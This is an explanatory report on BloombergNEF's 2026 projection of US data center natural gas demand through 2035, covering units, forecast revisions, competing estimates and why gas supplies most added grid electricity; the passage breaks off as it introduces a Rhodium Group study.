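# The projection that US data centers will burn more natural gas than Germany and Japan combined by 2035

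## What was projected in September 2026 and the units it uses

In September 2026, the energy research firm BloombergNEF projected that power plants will burn 15 billion cubic feet per day (Bcf/d) more natural gas for US data centers by 2035 than in 2025. That increase equals about a sixth of all the gas the United States used in 2025. Most of the expected growth comes from data centers that train and run artificial intelligence. Several news outlets reported a smaller additional amount for gas plants at the data centers themselves, for a total of about 18 Bcf/d. They wrote that US data centers could burn more gas by 2035 than Germany and Japan combined.

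BloombergNEF is owned by Bloomberg LP, the financial data and media company, according to Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20* (2026). It was called New Energy Finance, hence NEF, until Bloomberg bought it in 2009. BloombergNEF sells forecasts of energy supply, demand and prices to subscribers and publishes some reports for free. In July 2026, it forecast that terminals exporting liquefied natural gas (LNG, gas cooled so that ships can carry it) would drive the fastest growth in demand for US gas, according to Semafor's *Global market faces LNG glut, while US forecasts shortfall* (2026).

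Only subscribers can read the full data center forecast, so the public gets the figures from news reports. Bloomberg News, which has the same owner as BloombergNEF, published an account of the forecast on September 14, 2026, and other outlets based their reports on that account or on one another's.

The 15 Bcf/d forecast already accounts for the possibility that many planned projects may never be completed, according to ServerNews' *Дата-центры США будут потреблять больше газа, чем большинство стран* (2026), a Russian summary of the Bloomberg article in metric units. The summary puts gas's share of the electricity for data centers that draw on the public grid at 69%. It also relays BloombergNEF's caveat that the forecast has a large margin of error in both directions, but gives no range.

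In December 2025 the firm forecast 6.9 Bcf/d. The new figure is 117% higher, according to Tom's Hardware's *US AI data centers projected to become the fifth-largest natural gas consumer*. The increase reflects a much larger forecast of data center capacity, which rose 83%, from 106 gigawatts in December (Energy Connects' *What AI Bubble?*, 2025) to 194. The gas forecast may have grown faster than the capacity forecast partly because of how the gas is counted. If both gas figures count only growth, they leave out what data centers burned at the start, and subtracting the same amount from two totals increases the ratio between them. For example, 180 is 1.8 times 100, but after subtracting 30 from each, the larger number is 2.1 times the smaller. A bigger role for gas could also explain some of the difference.

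*U.S. data centers could use more gas than Germany and Japan combined* (2026) separately lists 2.9 to 3.4 billion cubic feet per day (Bcf/d) of gas for new on-site plants that power data centers directly. The brief comes from Oil & Gas Watch, the news service of the US environmental group Environmental Integrity Project, and draws on coverage by the technology site TechCrunch.

### Gas, electricity and the units

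Natural gas is a fossil fuel, mostly methane, that producers extract from underground rock and pipe to homes, factories, power plants and export terminals. The US industry measures it in cubic feet at a standard temperature and pressure, while most other countries keep their gas statistics in billions of cubic meters. One billion cubic feet per day (Bcf/d) is about 28.3 million cubic meters per day, or 10.3 billion cubic meters per year, so 15 Bcf/d is about 155 billion cubic meters per year.

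The Energy Information Administration, the US government's energy statistics agency, expected the country to produce 107.7 Bcf/d of natural gas in 2025 and use 91.8, according to Reuters' *US natgas output and demand to hit record highs in 2025* (2025). An extra 15 Bcf/d would raise that use by 16%, and an extra 18 by about 20%.

The heat that gas releases matters more to a power plant than the gas's volume. Engineers and traders in the United States measure heat in British thermal units (Btu). One Btu warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Burning a cubic foot of gas releases roughly 1,000 Btu, so a thousand cubic feet release about a million Btu (MMBtu), the unit in which US gas is priced.

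Most gas plants generate electricity with a gas turbine, which is similar to a jet engine. A compressor forces air into a chamber where gas burns, and the hot exhaust spins blades on a shaft that turns a generator. In a simple-cycle (or single-cycle) plant, the exhaust then escapes, still very hot. A combined-cycle plant sends the exhaust through a boiler and uses the steam to drive a second turbine, which produces more electricity from the same gas. Fortune reports that data center developers would prefer combined-cycle plants, but the equipment takes years to get, and simple-cycle units are now among the most common in their plans. Some on-site plants use large piston engines instead of turbines.

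Engineers compare these plants by heat rate, the Btu of fuel a plant burns for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it produces. A lower heat rate means a more efficient plant. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,412 Btu, so a plant that wasted nothing would have a heat rate of 3,412. A modern combined-cycle plant needs about 6,500 to 7,000 Btu, so it turns around half of the heat into electricity. Simple-cycle plants typically need 9,000 to 11,000 Btu and convert about a third.

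Electricity itself comes in two kinds of number, and articles about data centers often confuse them. Power is a rate. A gigawatt (GW), a million kilowatts, describes how fast a plant produces electricity or a data center consumes it at a given moment; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor and can supply about 750,000 US homes, according to Energy Connects. Energy is the amount that builds up over time. One gigawatt for one hour is a gigawatt-hour, and a thousand of those make a terawatt-hour (TWh). The year has 8,760 hours, which is all one needs to get from one to the other. For example, BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a free report from November, has data centers worldwide using 2,354 TWh in 2035. Dividing by the hours gives a continuous average of about 269 GW. (Bcf/d is a rate as well, so it belongs with gigawatts and not with terawatt-hours.)

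An average of 269 GW requires more than 269 GW of equipment, because data centers and power plants seldom run at their maximum all year. When a developer announces a "1 GW" data center or plant, the number is normally its capacity, the most it can draw or produce. Utilization is the average divided by capacity. A 1 GW plant that produces 5,256 gigawatt-hours in a year has averaged 0.6 GW, a utilization of 60%. For plants at data centers, the emissions estimate in the Fortune article used a range from 60%, treated as the industry average, to 100%, for plants that run around the clock.

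With capacity, utilization and heat rate one can work out how much gas a plant burns:

gas use in Bcf/d = capacity in GW × utilization × heat rate × 0.000024

The last factor converts the units. A gigawatt over 24 hours is 24 million kilowatt-hours, and each cubic foot of gas supplies about 1,000 Btu. A 1 GW combined-cycle plant with a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour burns 0.168 Bcf/d at full use and 0.10 Bcf/d at 60%. A simple-cycle plant of the same size, with a heat rate of 10,000, burns 0.24 Bcf/d at full use and 0.14 Bcf/d at 60%. So if a developer says only that it will build a gigawatt of gas power, the amount of gas burned could differ by a factor of more than two.

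The energy data company Enverus uses a rule of thumb that a 1 GW data center needs about 140 million cubic feet of gas per day (0.14 Bcf/d). If the data center drew its full gigawatt all year, the plant supplying it would need a heat rate of about 5,800 Btu per kWh, which is better than almost any working plant achieves. At a more ordinary heat rate of 7,000, which is still efficient, the rule implies that the data center draws 83% of its stated size on average. This second reading is more plausible.

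### Power from the grid and power on site

A grid-connected data center buys electricity from a public network that pools the output of gas, coal, nuclear, wind and solar plants, so nobody can trace its supply to a particular plant. To calculate the gas it "burns", a forecaster has to estimate how much of that supply comes from gas plants, either existing ones that run for more hours or new ones built to meet the demand. BloombergNEF's 69% is such an estimate. The pooling is also why Enverus expects gas demand to grow by less than it would if gas plants supplied all the new data centers.

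The other way is to build a gas plant at or beside the data center to power it directly. People in the industry call this "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the utility's meter. Gas use is easier to account for in this case because all of the plant's electricity comes from gas, so there is no share to estimate.

Developers choose on-site plants chiefly to save time. Operators planned them while waiting for grid connections, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). That wait now lasts four to seven years in the busiest areas, according to Kennedy's *Quantifying the AI data centre backlash, in Bcf/d* (2026), an article for the newsletter Energy Flux.

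How much gas an on-site plant burns depends on how it is used. Kennedy distinguishes plants that run day and night as the main supply, plants that stand by as backup, and bridge plants that supply power until the grid connection arrives. A backup plant may burn almost nothing in a normal year. A bridge plant can run heavily for several years and then stop, in which case it might add little to gas use in 2035. But BloombergNEF warns that once the owner has paid for a bridge plant, it may make economic sense to keep running it.

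The distinction between on-site and grid-connected supply is also not always clear. A data center with a bridge plant generates power on site at first and connects to the grid later, so a forecaster who counts both kinds of supply must avoid counting its demand twice. Some data centers are also subject to "bring your own generation" rules, which require them to add new power supply to the grid to offset what they use. BloombergNEF points out that in many US regions, a developer can meet such a rule by investing in a new gas plant. Although the plant is built because of one customer, it feeds the public grid, so its gas should be counted as grid-connected demand.

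### 15 or 18 Bcf/d

News accounts of the September projection agree on a very large increase. They differ on what the number measures.

| Account | Amount | What it measures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, September 15 | 15 Bcf/d | Growth in the headline, total use in the text | Fifth-largest gas consumer in the world |
| ServerNews, September 17 | 15 Bcf/d, in metric units | Growth in gas burned for data center electricity | More than any country except the US, Russia, China and Iran |
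| Oil & Gas Watch, September 17 | About 18 Bcf/d | Gas for grid-connected data centers plus on-site plants | More than Germany and Japan combined |

Data centers already consume gas-fired electricity, so their total gas use in 2035 would be the 15 Bcf/d of growth plus whatever they accounted for at the start. Tom's Hardware also writes "up to" 15 Bcf/d, which presents a central estimate as a maximum. BloombergNEF cautions that the forecast has a large error in both directions, so growth could also exceed 15 Bcf/d.

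The fifth-place ranking compares the projected increase in US data centers' gas use by 2035 with the total amount each country burns now. US data centers are also part of the US total, so they would not rank fifth on any list of separate consumers. The ranking is a reasonable indication of size, but it isn't a forecast of the order in 2035, because the other countries' gas use may have changed considerably by then.

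The comparison with Germany and Japan spread quickly. Rahmoune (2026) used it in the headline of *Les data centers américains pourraient consommer d'ici 10 ans plus de gaz*, on the French site Clubic, and Hale (2026) did the same a day later in *US data center natural gas consumption could surpass Germany and Japan combined*, on TechRadar. The comparison adds the two countries' gas use together, whereas the ranking takes countries one at a time. Oil & Gas Watch makes the comparison using the larger figure of 18 Bcf/d, and it may not hold at 15 Bcf/d.

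Published accounts conflict on the origin of the 18 Bcf/d figure. Oil & Gas Watch adds 15 Bcf/d for grid-connected data centers and 2.9–3.4 Bcf/d for on-site plants, which makes 17.9–18.4 Bcf/d. ServerNews gives 18 Bcf/d (510 million cubic meters per day) as the growth in the whole US power sector's gas use for all customers between 2025 and 2035, to a total of about 54 Bcf/d.

Both accounts may be right, and the match may be a coincidence. In that case, grid power plants would burn 18 Bcf/d more, with 15 serving data centers and 3 serving everyone else. On-site plants would burn roughly another 3 Bcf/d outside the power sector's total, so data centers would account for about 18 Bcf/d.

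Alternatively, the two 18s may be the same number. The power sector's growth would then consist of 15 for grid-connected data centers and 3 for on-site plants. Data centers would again account for about 18, but gas use for all other electricity customers would not grow on net over the ten years.

The remaining possibility is that the headline figure includes the on-site plants twice. ServerNews describes the 15 Bcf/d as gas for data center electricity, without limiting it to grid power. If that wording is exact, the 15 Bcf/d already includes the on-site plants. The correct figure for data centers would then be 15 Bcf/d, and the 18 Bcf/d would apply only to the power sector.

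The details in the Oil & Gas Watch brief may not all be reliable. It calls 18 Bcf/d nearly double the previous forecast, but 18 is 2.6 times 6.9, and even 15 is more than double. "Nearly double" describes the change in the capacity forecast, as in the Tom's Hardware title *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW*, and the brief may have confused the two. This error does not show that the brief's split between grid-connected and on-site gas is wrong. The split is specific, and the brief names TechCrunch as the source.

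BloombergNEF's subscriber report should settle the matter. Without it, 15 Bcf/d of growth is the safer figure to attribute to the firm, since all three accounts include it. The 18 Bcf/d figure may well be a correct total for data centers, but it depends on an addition that BloombergNEF has not publicly confirmed.

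## How many data centers the projection assumes

The gas projection assumes 194 GW of data center capacity, a figure from a forecast BloombergNEF published on July 21, 2026. That is about four times the 47 GW the firm counted at the end of 2025.

BloombergNEF starts with a list of announced data centers, then estimates when each could open. It adds the time for preconstruction, when a developer secures land, power and permits, to the time for construction. *Power for AI* (Kou and Limandibhratha, April 2025) put these at 4.8 and 2.4 years for a typical US project, or about seven years in total. To account for projects that never open, BloombergNEF uses developers' past completion rates, according to Latitude Media.

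Suppose a developer announces a 1 GW campus in mid-2026. If similar projects took eight years and developers finished 60% of them (an invented figure), the campus would add 0.6 GW to the forecast from mid-2034.

BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), a free summary, projects 118 GW of capacity in 2030 and 194 GW in 2035. Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, here Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon Web Services) would have 57 GW of the 2035 total, and other developers would have 138 GW. More than half of the capacity would train or run AI models.

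BloombergNEF is roughly assuming that developers will keep up slightly more than the 2025 pace for ten years. Growing from 47 to 118 GW in five years takes about 14 GW a year, and the five years after that need about 15 GW a year. In 2025, the power that the grid supplies to US data centers rose 25%, or about 13 GW, to 64.4 GW, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). That count comes from 451 Research, a research group within S&P, and includes cryptocurrency mines, so its totals don't match BloombergNEF's.

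Data centers would use about 20% of US electricity in 2035, up from 5.9% now. Heatmap's *Data Centers Will Use Enough Electricity to Power Every U.S. Household* gives a share of 12% for 2030 and an average draw of 120 GW in 2035. The article attributes the 120 GW to AI alone, but the figure fits data centers as a whole, because it comes to about 1,050 TWh over a year, which would be 20% of a national total of about 5,250 TWh. The 120 GW figure also implies a utilization of 62%.

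### Two increases in 15 months

The July increase from 106 to 194 GW followed a smaller one in December 2025, from 78 GW.

| Forecast | Capacity in 2030 | Capacity in 2035 | Average use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 64 GW | 78 GW | 49 GW |
| December 2025 | about 78 GW | 106 GW | about 73 GW |
| July 2026 | 118 GW | 194 GW | 120 GW |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from published percentages. BloombergNEF's July forecast for 2030 was 52% above its December forecast, which was 21% above its April forecast, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. Data Centers May Need Even More Power*. By December, BloombergNEF expected capacity to reach in 2030 the level it had forecast in April for 2035. The December forecast also had average utilization rising from 59% to 69%, according to TechCrunch's *Data center energy demand forecasted to soar nearly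 300% through 2035*.

New projects drove the December increase. BloombergNEF's *AI and the Power Grid* reports that the firm added nearly 150 projects to its list in a year and that almost a quarter of them were larger than 0.5 GW, more than double the previous year's share. Projects take about seven years, so those at an early stage mostly affect the last years of the forecast, which helps explain why both revisions raised the forecast for 2035 more than the one for 2030.

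By July developers had announced another 101 GW, which BloombergNEF calls the biggest reason for the second increase. A year earlier the firm's analysts considered a 1 GW project large, but the list now has more than 70 projects of that size and a few of up to 10 GW, according to Utility Dive (2026).

New announcements probably can't explain the whole 88 GW increase in the forecast for 2035, though. If nothing else had changed, developers would have to finish 87% of the newly announced capacity by then, which is a very high rate for projects that are mostly at an early stage. Shorter development times, which the firm also reports, would add to the forecast by bringing older projects into the forecast period.

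The starting point was also too low. BloombergNEF had expected about 40 GW at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 16% higher. Its estimate was furthest off in Texas, where it had expected 7.4 GW on the state's main grid and later counted 8.9 GW.

AI accounts for most of the upward revision. In December the firm expected AI to take up close to 40% of capacity in 2035, or about 42 GW. It now expects AI to take up more than half of 194 GW, or at least 97 GW, so AI contributed at least 55 of the additional 88 GW.

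Between the December and July forecasts, projected capacity rose 83%, while projected average electricity use rose about 64%, if both forecasts define utilization the same way. Gas use depends on average electricity use, so the 83% figure overstates the growth in demand behind the gas projection.

### A second estimate from chip sales

BloombergNEF also made an estimate based on AI chips instead of construction projects. Bloomberg Intelligence, another research arm of Bloomberg LP, forecasts how many AI chips will be sold. BloombergNEF uses that forecast to estimate how much data center capacity the chips would need and how much of it would be in the United States. It estimates that up to 325 GW would be added worldwide between 2023 and 2033, of which 207 GW, or 64%, would be in the US.

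The chip estimate assumes that only the supply of chips limits construction, so BloombergNEF treats it as an upper bound and keeps the project-based forecast as its base case. The chip estimate exceeds the base case by 42 GW in 2030 and 63 GW in 2033. BloombergNEF attributes the gap to a lack of power for new data centers. It says the real shortfall is larger, because the chip estimate covers only AI servers while the base case covers all data centers.

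Companies are unlikely to keep buying chips that they can't plug in. Instead, the firm says, owners could replace old chips sooner and reuse the space, send more chips abroad, or buy fewer of them. Developers could also build data centers and power plants faster than ever before. Only this faster construction would push US capacity, and with it gas use, above the base case.

The chip estimate shows that a lack of chips is unlikely to hold back the base case of 194 GW over the whole decade, though it might in the next year or two. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich countries on energy, expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to last at least through the end of 2027 (*Key Questions on Energy and AI*, 2026). The two methods also aren't fully independent. Companies order chips and announce data centers because they expect demand for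 AI to grow, and if they are wrong, both estimates are too high.

### Developers who have never built a data center

BloombergNEF found that 52 of the 100 largest projects on its list came from companies that had never built a data center. Those 52 projects total 87 GW. Experienced developers are also attempting much larger projects than before. For the 100 largest projects, the median ratio of a project's size to its developer's largest completed project rose from 2.1 in early 2015 to 8.7 in late 2025. At a ratio of 8.7, a company planning a 1 GW campus has completed nothing larger than about 115 MW.

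The firm discounts its list using past completion rates, which mostly reflect experienced developers, and newcomers may do worse. Mark Daly, a co-author of the forecast, told Latitude Media that the rates could be "too generous", given how hard it has become to get labor, equipment and grid connections. Lloyd Arnold, another co-author, said that inexperience raises the risk of problems but doesn't necessarily mean more cancellations, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Forecasts Keep Climbing and So Does Public Opposition*.

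Delays could lower the figure for 2035 even if every project is eventually finished. Hyperscalers now take 5.3 years to develop a data center, while other companies take 8.4. Nearly all of the difference comes before construction, a stage that takes hyperscalers 3 years and the others 5.7. A company outside the big four that began work in July 2026 and took the usual 8.4 years would open its data center around the end of 2034. A further delay of little more than a year would push all of its gas use past 2035. Such companies account for about 70% of the capacity in the forecast.

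There is a limit to how much the first-time developers on the top-100 list can change the result. If every one of their projects failed, the forecast would lose at most 87 GW and fall to about 107, almost exactly where it stood in December 2025. The real loss would be smaller, because BloombergNEF has already discounted these projects and some would open after 2035 in any case. (The forecast also depends on data centers getting enough on-site gas power, and on local opposition not becoming much more effective.)

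### How the forecast compares with others

Daly described the project-based forecast to Heatmap as "middle-of-the-road to bearish", which seems fair for 2030. Estimates of US capacity that year differ by up to about 100 GW. BloombergNEF forecasts 118 GW, while 451 Research is near the top with 183 GW. The lowest estimate BloombergNEF cited was 56 GW, from the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit funded by US utilities. Heatmap describes the 56 GW as new capacity. If that is right, including existing data centers would bring it much closer to the other forecasts.

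Other forecasters have been raising their numbers too. In June 2025, 451 Research expected 117 GW in 2030. By that autumn it expected 134 GW, according to S&P Global (2025). The current figure of 183 GW dates from April 2026. The Electric Power Research Institute has more than doubled its 2024 estimate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the forecasters are reacting to the same announcements.

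BloombergNEF's projection for 2035 is well above that of at least one major competitor. CERA, the energy research group at S&P Global, expects US data centers to use about 700 TWh that year, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026). Its range runs from about 400 TWh if demand slows to more than 1,000 if demand surges, so BloombergNEF's central figure of about 1,050 TWh is near CERA's high case. CERA may count fewer kinds of data center, since it puts current use at around 100 TWh, about half of what BloombergNEF's figures imply. But BloombergNEF also projects more growth, about 840 TWh compared with CERA's 600.

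CERA has also surveyed forecasts by US utilities. As of February 2024, these totaled about 400 TWh for 2035, excluding cryptocurrency mining. By March 2026, the total had risen to 1,350 TWh, almost twice CERA's own forecast.

The IEA is more cautious about the next few years. In *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, it expected data centers' electricity use worldwide to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. In November 2026, its annual World Energy Outlook put the 2030 figure at 1,000 TWh under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The outlook's main scenarios for energy as a whole barely changed from the year before, according to Evans (2026) in *IEA*, a Carbon Brief article.

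The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* projects that total US electricity use will grow by nearly 2% a year, with data centers responsible for around half of the increase. That would raise data centers' share of US electricity from 5.9% to about 10% in 2030, close to BloombergNEF's 12%. The IEA thinks shortages of equipment and chips make faster growth before 2030 less likely, but that demand could rise faster afterward, once manufacturers have expanded. BloombergNEF's July revision similarly raised its projection for 2035 more than its projection for 2030.

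BloombergNEF has also raised its forecast of how much electricity data centers worldwide will use in 2035, from 1,200 TWh in its April 2025 forecast to 2,354 TWh by November 2026. The higher figure is 7% of the world's electricity, and the US would account for about 45% of it. Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) puts data centers at only 4% of global electricity in 2035. Rystad, a Norwegian research firm, also works project by project, and concludes that developers are unlikely to complete more than half of the announced capacity by 2035. Two firms using the same general approach can reach very different totals, depending on how many projects they expect to fail.

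### Double counting and the forecasts of 2000

Critics of data center forecasts often point out that a developer may ask several utilities for power and then build at only one site. If every utility includes the request in its forecast, the same data center is counted several times. There is good evidence that many of the requests utilities hold are doubtful. When Ohio Power began requiring large customers to commit money, its requests fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW, according to BloombergNEF, though some of the developers who left may have taken real projects elsewhere. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, lowered its forecast for summer 2027 after looking more closely at data center requests, according to Energy Connects' *AI and Affordability Dominate First Day of BloombergNEF Energy Summit*.

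This double counting is a serious problem for the 1,350 TWh in the utility forecasts and a smaller one for the 194 GW. BloombergNEF keeps its own list of projects and discounts it, so a developer's spare requests should mostly drop out. A less obvious kind of double counting could remain. Many companies outside the big four build data centers to rent out, and two of them may be planning separate campuses in the hope of attracting the same tenant. Both projects would have real sites, but only one would fill up. If developers were planning far more space than the tenants' chips could fill, the base case should exceed the chip estimate. It doesn't, which is some evidence against widespread double counting of this kind.

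A second objection is that people have predicted an electricity boom from computers before, and it never came. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes magazine that computers and the internet already used about 13% of US electricity and could use half of it within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory then estimated the share at about 3%, even with telephone equipment and electronics factories included. Orders for gas turbines reached 66 GW in 2000 and later fell to 11 GW a year or less, although the deregulation of electricity markets contributed more to that cycle than computers did.

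Better efficiency again held down electricity demand in the 2010s. Eric Masanet and colleagues reported in the journal Science in 2020 that computing in the world's data centers grew roughly sixfold between 2010 and 2018, while the centers' electricity use rose by only about 6%.

The comparison with 1999 is weaker than it appears, because Huber and Mills overestimated how much electricity computers were using at the time. Today's forecasters have a much better count of existing data centers, and their recent errors have been on the low side. BloombergNEF and 451 Research both underestimated 2025, with 451 Research expecting 58 GW and counting 64.4 GW. The IEA's projection for that year was about right, with global data center electricity use up 17%.

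Efficiency is improving quickly now too, but so far it hasn't stopped electricity use from growing. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year, yet electricity use at AI data centers grew by 50% in 2025. More people use AI, and newer uses such as generating video or carrying out long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. We don't know whether use will keep growing faster than efficiency improves until 2035. The accurate forecast for 2025 is weak evidence that it will, because most of the data centers that opened that year were already under construction when the forecast was made, while many of those in the 2035 figure have no building permit yet.

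A loss of funding is harder to rule out. The IEA notes that data center spending now exceeds what technology companies can fund on their own, so construction depends on lenders and investors who expect AI to become very profitable. Inside Climate News doubts that it will, and points to a report that OpenAI was on course to miss its advertising revenue target by about 90%. However, the four hyperscalers could spend $700 billion in 2026, which suggests that the industry is still confident. If investors did pull back, developers could abandon many projects at once, and past completion rates would be a poor guide to how many data centers get built.

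## Why gas supplies most of the added grid electricity

BloombergNEF expects gas to supply 69% of the electricity for grid-connected data centers. In 2025 gas produced only about 40% of all US electricity, according to S&P Global. The shares probably differ because the 69% covers only the extra electricity that plants generate to meet data center demand.

The gas projection depends heavily on this share. If gas supplied 40% of the same amount of data center electricity, projected gas use would fall from 15 Bcf/d to 8.7 Bcf/d.

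### Two ways to count a data center's gas

The plants on a hypothetical grid produce 100 GW on average. Gas plants provide 40 GW, nuclear plants 20 GW, coal plants 15 GW, and wind, solar and hydroelectric plants 25 GW. A new data center then starts drawing a steady 1 GW.

One method assigns every customer the grid's average mix of power sources. Under this method, the data center gets 40% of its power from gas, or 0.4 GW. At a heat rate of 7,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour, generating that power takes 0.067 Bcf/d of gas.

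The other method compares the grid with and without the data center. Nuclear, wind and solar plants cost little to run, so they were already producing nearly all they could. The extra gigawatt has to come from plants that can run more, which usually burn gas or coal. If gas plants provide 0.8 GW of it, the data center adds 0.134 Bcf/d of gas demand, twice as much as under the first method.

The result changes again if developers have time to build for the new demand. They might, for example, add wind and solar farms that produce 0.4 GW on average, while gas plants supply the rest.

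| Method | Power from gas | Gas burned |
|---|---|---|
| Average mix of the grid | 0.4 GW | 0.067 Bcf/d |
| Added generation, existing plants only | 0.8 GW | 0.134 Bcf/d |
| Added generation, with new plants | 0.6 GW | 0.101 Bcf/d |

The average mix can be used to divide a country's total gas use among its customers, because the shares add up to the total. A projection of how much more gas the country will burn because of data centers must be based on the sources that supply the added electricity.

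Technology companies often count their electricity sources by contract. A company that buys as much solar power over a year as its data center uses may report that the data center burns no gas, although at night it draws on whatever plants are running. The contract reduces gas use only if it leads someone to build a solar farm that would not otherwise exist. BloombergNEF's *Power-Hungry Data Centers Are Driving Green Energy Demand* warns that data center operators may simply displace other buyers of clean power. Large internet companies accounted for 43% of the clean power purchase agreements (long-term contracts for a plant's electricity) signed in 2024. The same problem arises when a data center buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, since the plant's former customers then need power from elsewhere.

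Public accounts of the September projection do not include BloombergNEF's method for calculating the 69%, but other figures from the firm suggest that it is gas's share of added generation. ServerNews put the whole power sector's gas use in 2035 at about 54 Bcf/d. At a heat rate of 7,500 Btu/kWh, that much gas would generate roughly 2,600 TWh, so gas would supply only about half of the 5,250 TWh the country would use that year. Data centers cluster in certain regions, some of which rely more on gas than the country as a whole, but that probably isn't enough to raise gas's share of their average mix to 69%.

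### How a model chooses the plants

Forecasters commonly estimate gas's share with a computer model that searches for the cheapest set of power plants. The model minimizes this sum:

total cost = yearly cost of building and maintaining plants + cost of running them in every hour

A forecaster enters the expected demand, existing plants, planned retirements, fuel prices, construction costs and tax credits into a model, and may limit how fast developers can build each type of plant. The model then calculates which plants to build and close, and how much to run each one, to meet demand in every hour with some capacity in reserve. To find how much gas use data centers add, the forecaster can run the model again without their demand and compare the results.

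Suppose gas costs $4 per million Btu. An existing plant that burns 7 million Btu per megawatt-hour can then produce another megawatt-hour for about $28 of fuel. The owner of a new plant also has to recover the construction cost. In March 2025, S&P Global reported that the chief executive of NextEra, a large developer of wind and solar farms, said this cost had risen from $785 to $2,400 per kilowatt. If the owner recovers 8% of the cost each year and runs the plant 85% of the time, construction adds about $8 per megawatt-hour at the old cost and $26 at the new one, bringing the total with fuel to about $36 or $54.

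Power from a solar farm that needed $45 per megawatt-hour would therefore be more expensive than power from a new gas plant at the old construction cost but cheaper than power from one at the new cost, at least in the hours when the sun shines. It would still be more expensive than power from the existing plant, at $28. A large enough tax credit could bring the solar farm's price below $28, and the model would then build solar farms even where existing gas plants had capacity to spare. Each additional dollar per million Btu in the fuel price raises the cost of power from these gas plants by $7 per megawatt-hour.

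Those tax credits are ending for wind and solar. Under the 2025 tax law, wind and solar farms that open after 2027 get no credit unless construction began by July 4, 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *US Renewable Power Growth Sets Record in 2025, Outlook Cloudy*. Developers who met the July deadline generally have until the end of 2030 to finish. Most wind and solar farms that open between 2031 and 2035, when BloombergNEF expects data centers to add 76 GW of capacity, will compete without the credit.

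Coal plant retirements can raise or lower the gas share. When a coal plant closes as planned, gas may replace much of its output, but data centers don't cause that increase in gas use. If the owner keeps the plant open because data centers need the power, coal supplies part of their electricity and gas supplies less.

### What favors gas

Data centers need power day and night, and a gas plant can run at any hour as long as it has fuel. Many existing gas plants could also run more than they do now. A 1 GW plant that goes from 60% to 85% utilization provides another 0.25 GW on average without new construction. That spare capacity mostly disappears on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, when nearly every plant is already running. The grid therefore needs some new plants or batteries for those hours, even if existing plants can supply most of the additional electricity over a year.

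For now, more gas power has to come mainly from existing plants. Developers planned to add 7.7 GW of gas capacity in 2026 and owners planned to retire 6 GW, which is a net increase of only 1.7 GW (S&P Global, 2026). More new plants should open later in the decade. BloombergNEF says developers could add 67.8 GW through 2030 while owners close 14.3 GW, which would be a net gain of 53.5 GW (Kaufman, Wade and colleagues, *Clean Energy Is Poised to Set New Records in the US*, Bloomberg, 2026).

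Natural gas has also been cheap in the United States, though a large rise in demand could push up its price. Gas producers argue that data center companies would accept higher prices. Toby Rice, the chief executive of the producer EQT, told S&P Global that energy is a small part of what a data center costs, so technology companies will pay for a secure supply. Rice has a financial interest in selling gas, and his argument also favors nuclear plants or solar farms with large batteries. Still, it shows a weakness of models that select plants by cost alone, since a buyer in a hurry may choose whichever source is available first.

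### What competes with gas

Solar is the alternative to gas that developers can add fastest in large amounts, but a data center that draws a steady 1 GW would need far more than 1 GW of panels to run on solar alone. It uses 24 GWh a day, while a 1 GW solar farm that averages 25% of its full output produces about 6 GWh, so it would need at least 4 GW of panels. It would also need about 14 GWh of storage to get through 14 hours without much sun, or 3.5 GW of batteries that last four hours at full output. Cloudy weeks and short winter days would require even more panels and storage.

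On a public grid, nobody has to build a complete power supply for one customer. Solar farms can supply power during the day, batteries in the evening, and gas plants in the remaining hours. Solar power and batteries can therefore reduce gas use long before the grid can do without gas plants. A model may project many new gas plants that run fairly little.

In October 2026, after making its gas projection in September, BloombergNEF raised its forecast of new US energy storage by 30% and said that hyperscalers had begun placing firm orders (Martucci, 2026, *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%*). The gas projection may not include this increase, but including it would lower the gas share by much less than 30%, because batteries only move electricity from one hour to another. They save gas when they charge on spare solar power and discharge in the evening, but save little or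 none when they charge from a gas plant.

Wind farms can complement solar because they can produce at night. BloombergNEF now expects developers to add 99.7 GW of onshore wind through 2036, 15% more than it previously forecast, partly because of data centers. At about 10 GW a year and a utilization of 35%, each year's new wind farms would produce an average of 3.5 GW.

Nuclear plants fit data centers' steady demand better than wind or solar farms, but take many years to build. Technology companies are signing contracts for nuclear power anyway. Buyers of all kinds contracted for 28.1 GW of clean power in the United States in the first half of 2026, up from 22.4 GW a year earlier, according to S&P Global's *Solar power purchase contracts dominate first half of 2026* (2026). Nuclear deals led in the first quarter and solar deals in the second. Deloitte's *Renewable Energy Industry Outlook*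 describes batteries as the fastest way to get clean power around the clock, because new nuclear, geothermal and hydroelectric plants take years to develop.

Keeping coal plants open is quicker than building new capacity. Owners planned to retire more than 4 GW of coal capacity in 2026. At 50% utilization, 4 GW of capacity would produce an average of 2 GW. Keeping those plants open could save about 0.34 Bcf/d of gas if combined-cycle gas plants would otherwise replace them.

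### Different costs, different winners

Carter, King and colleagues (2026) tested how much the result depends on costs. Their April study for the research firm Rhodium Group, *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy*, combined two levels of data center demand with three sets of cost assumptions.

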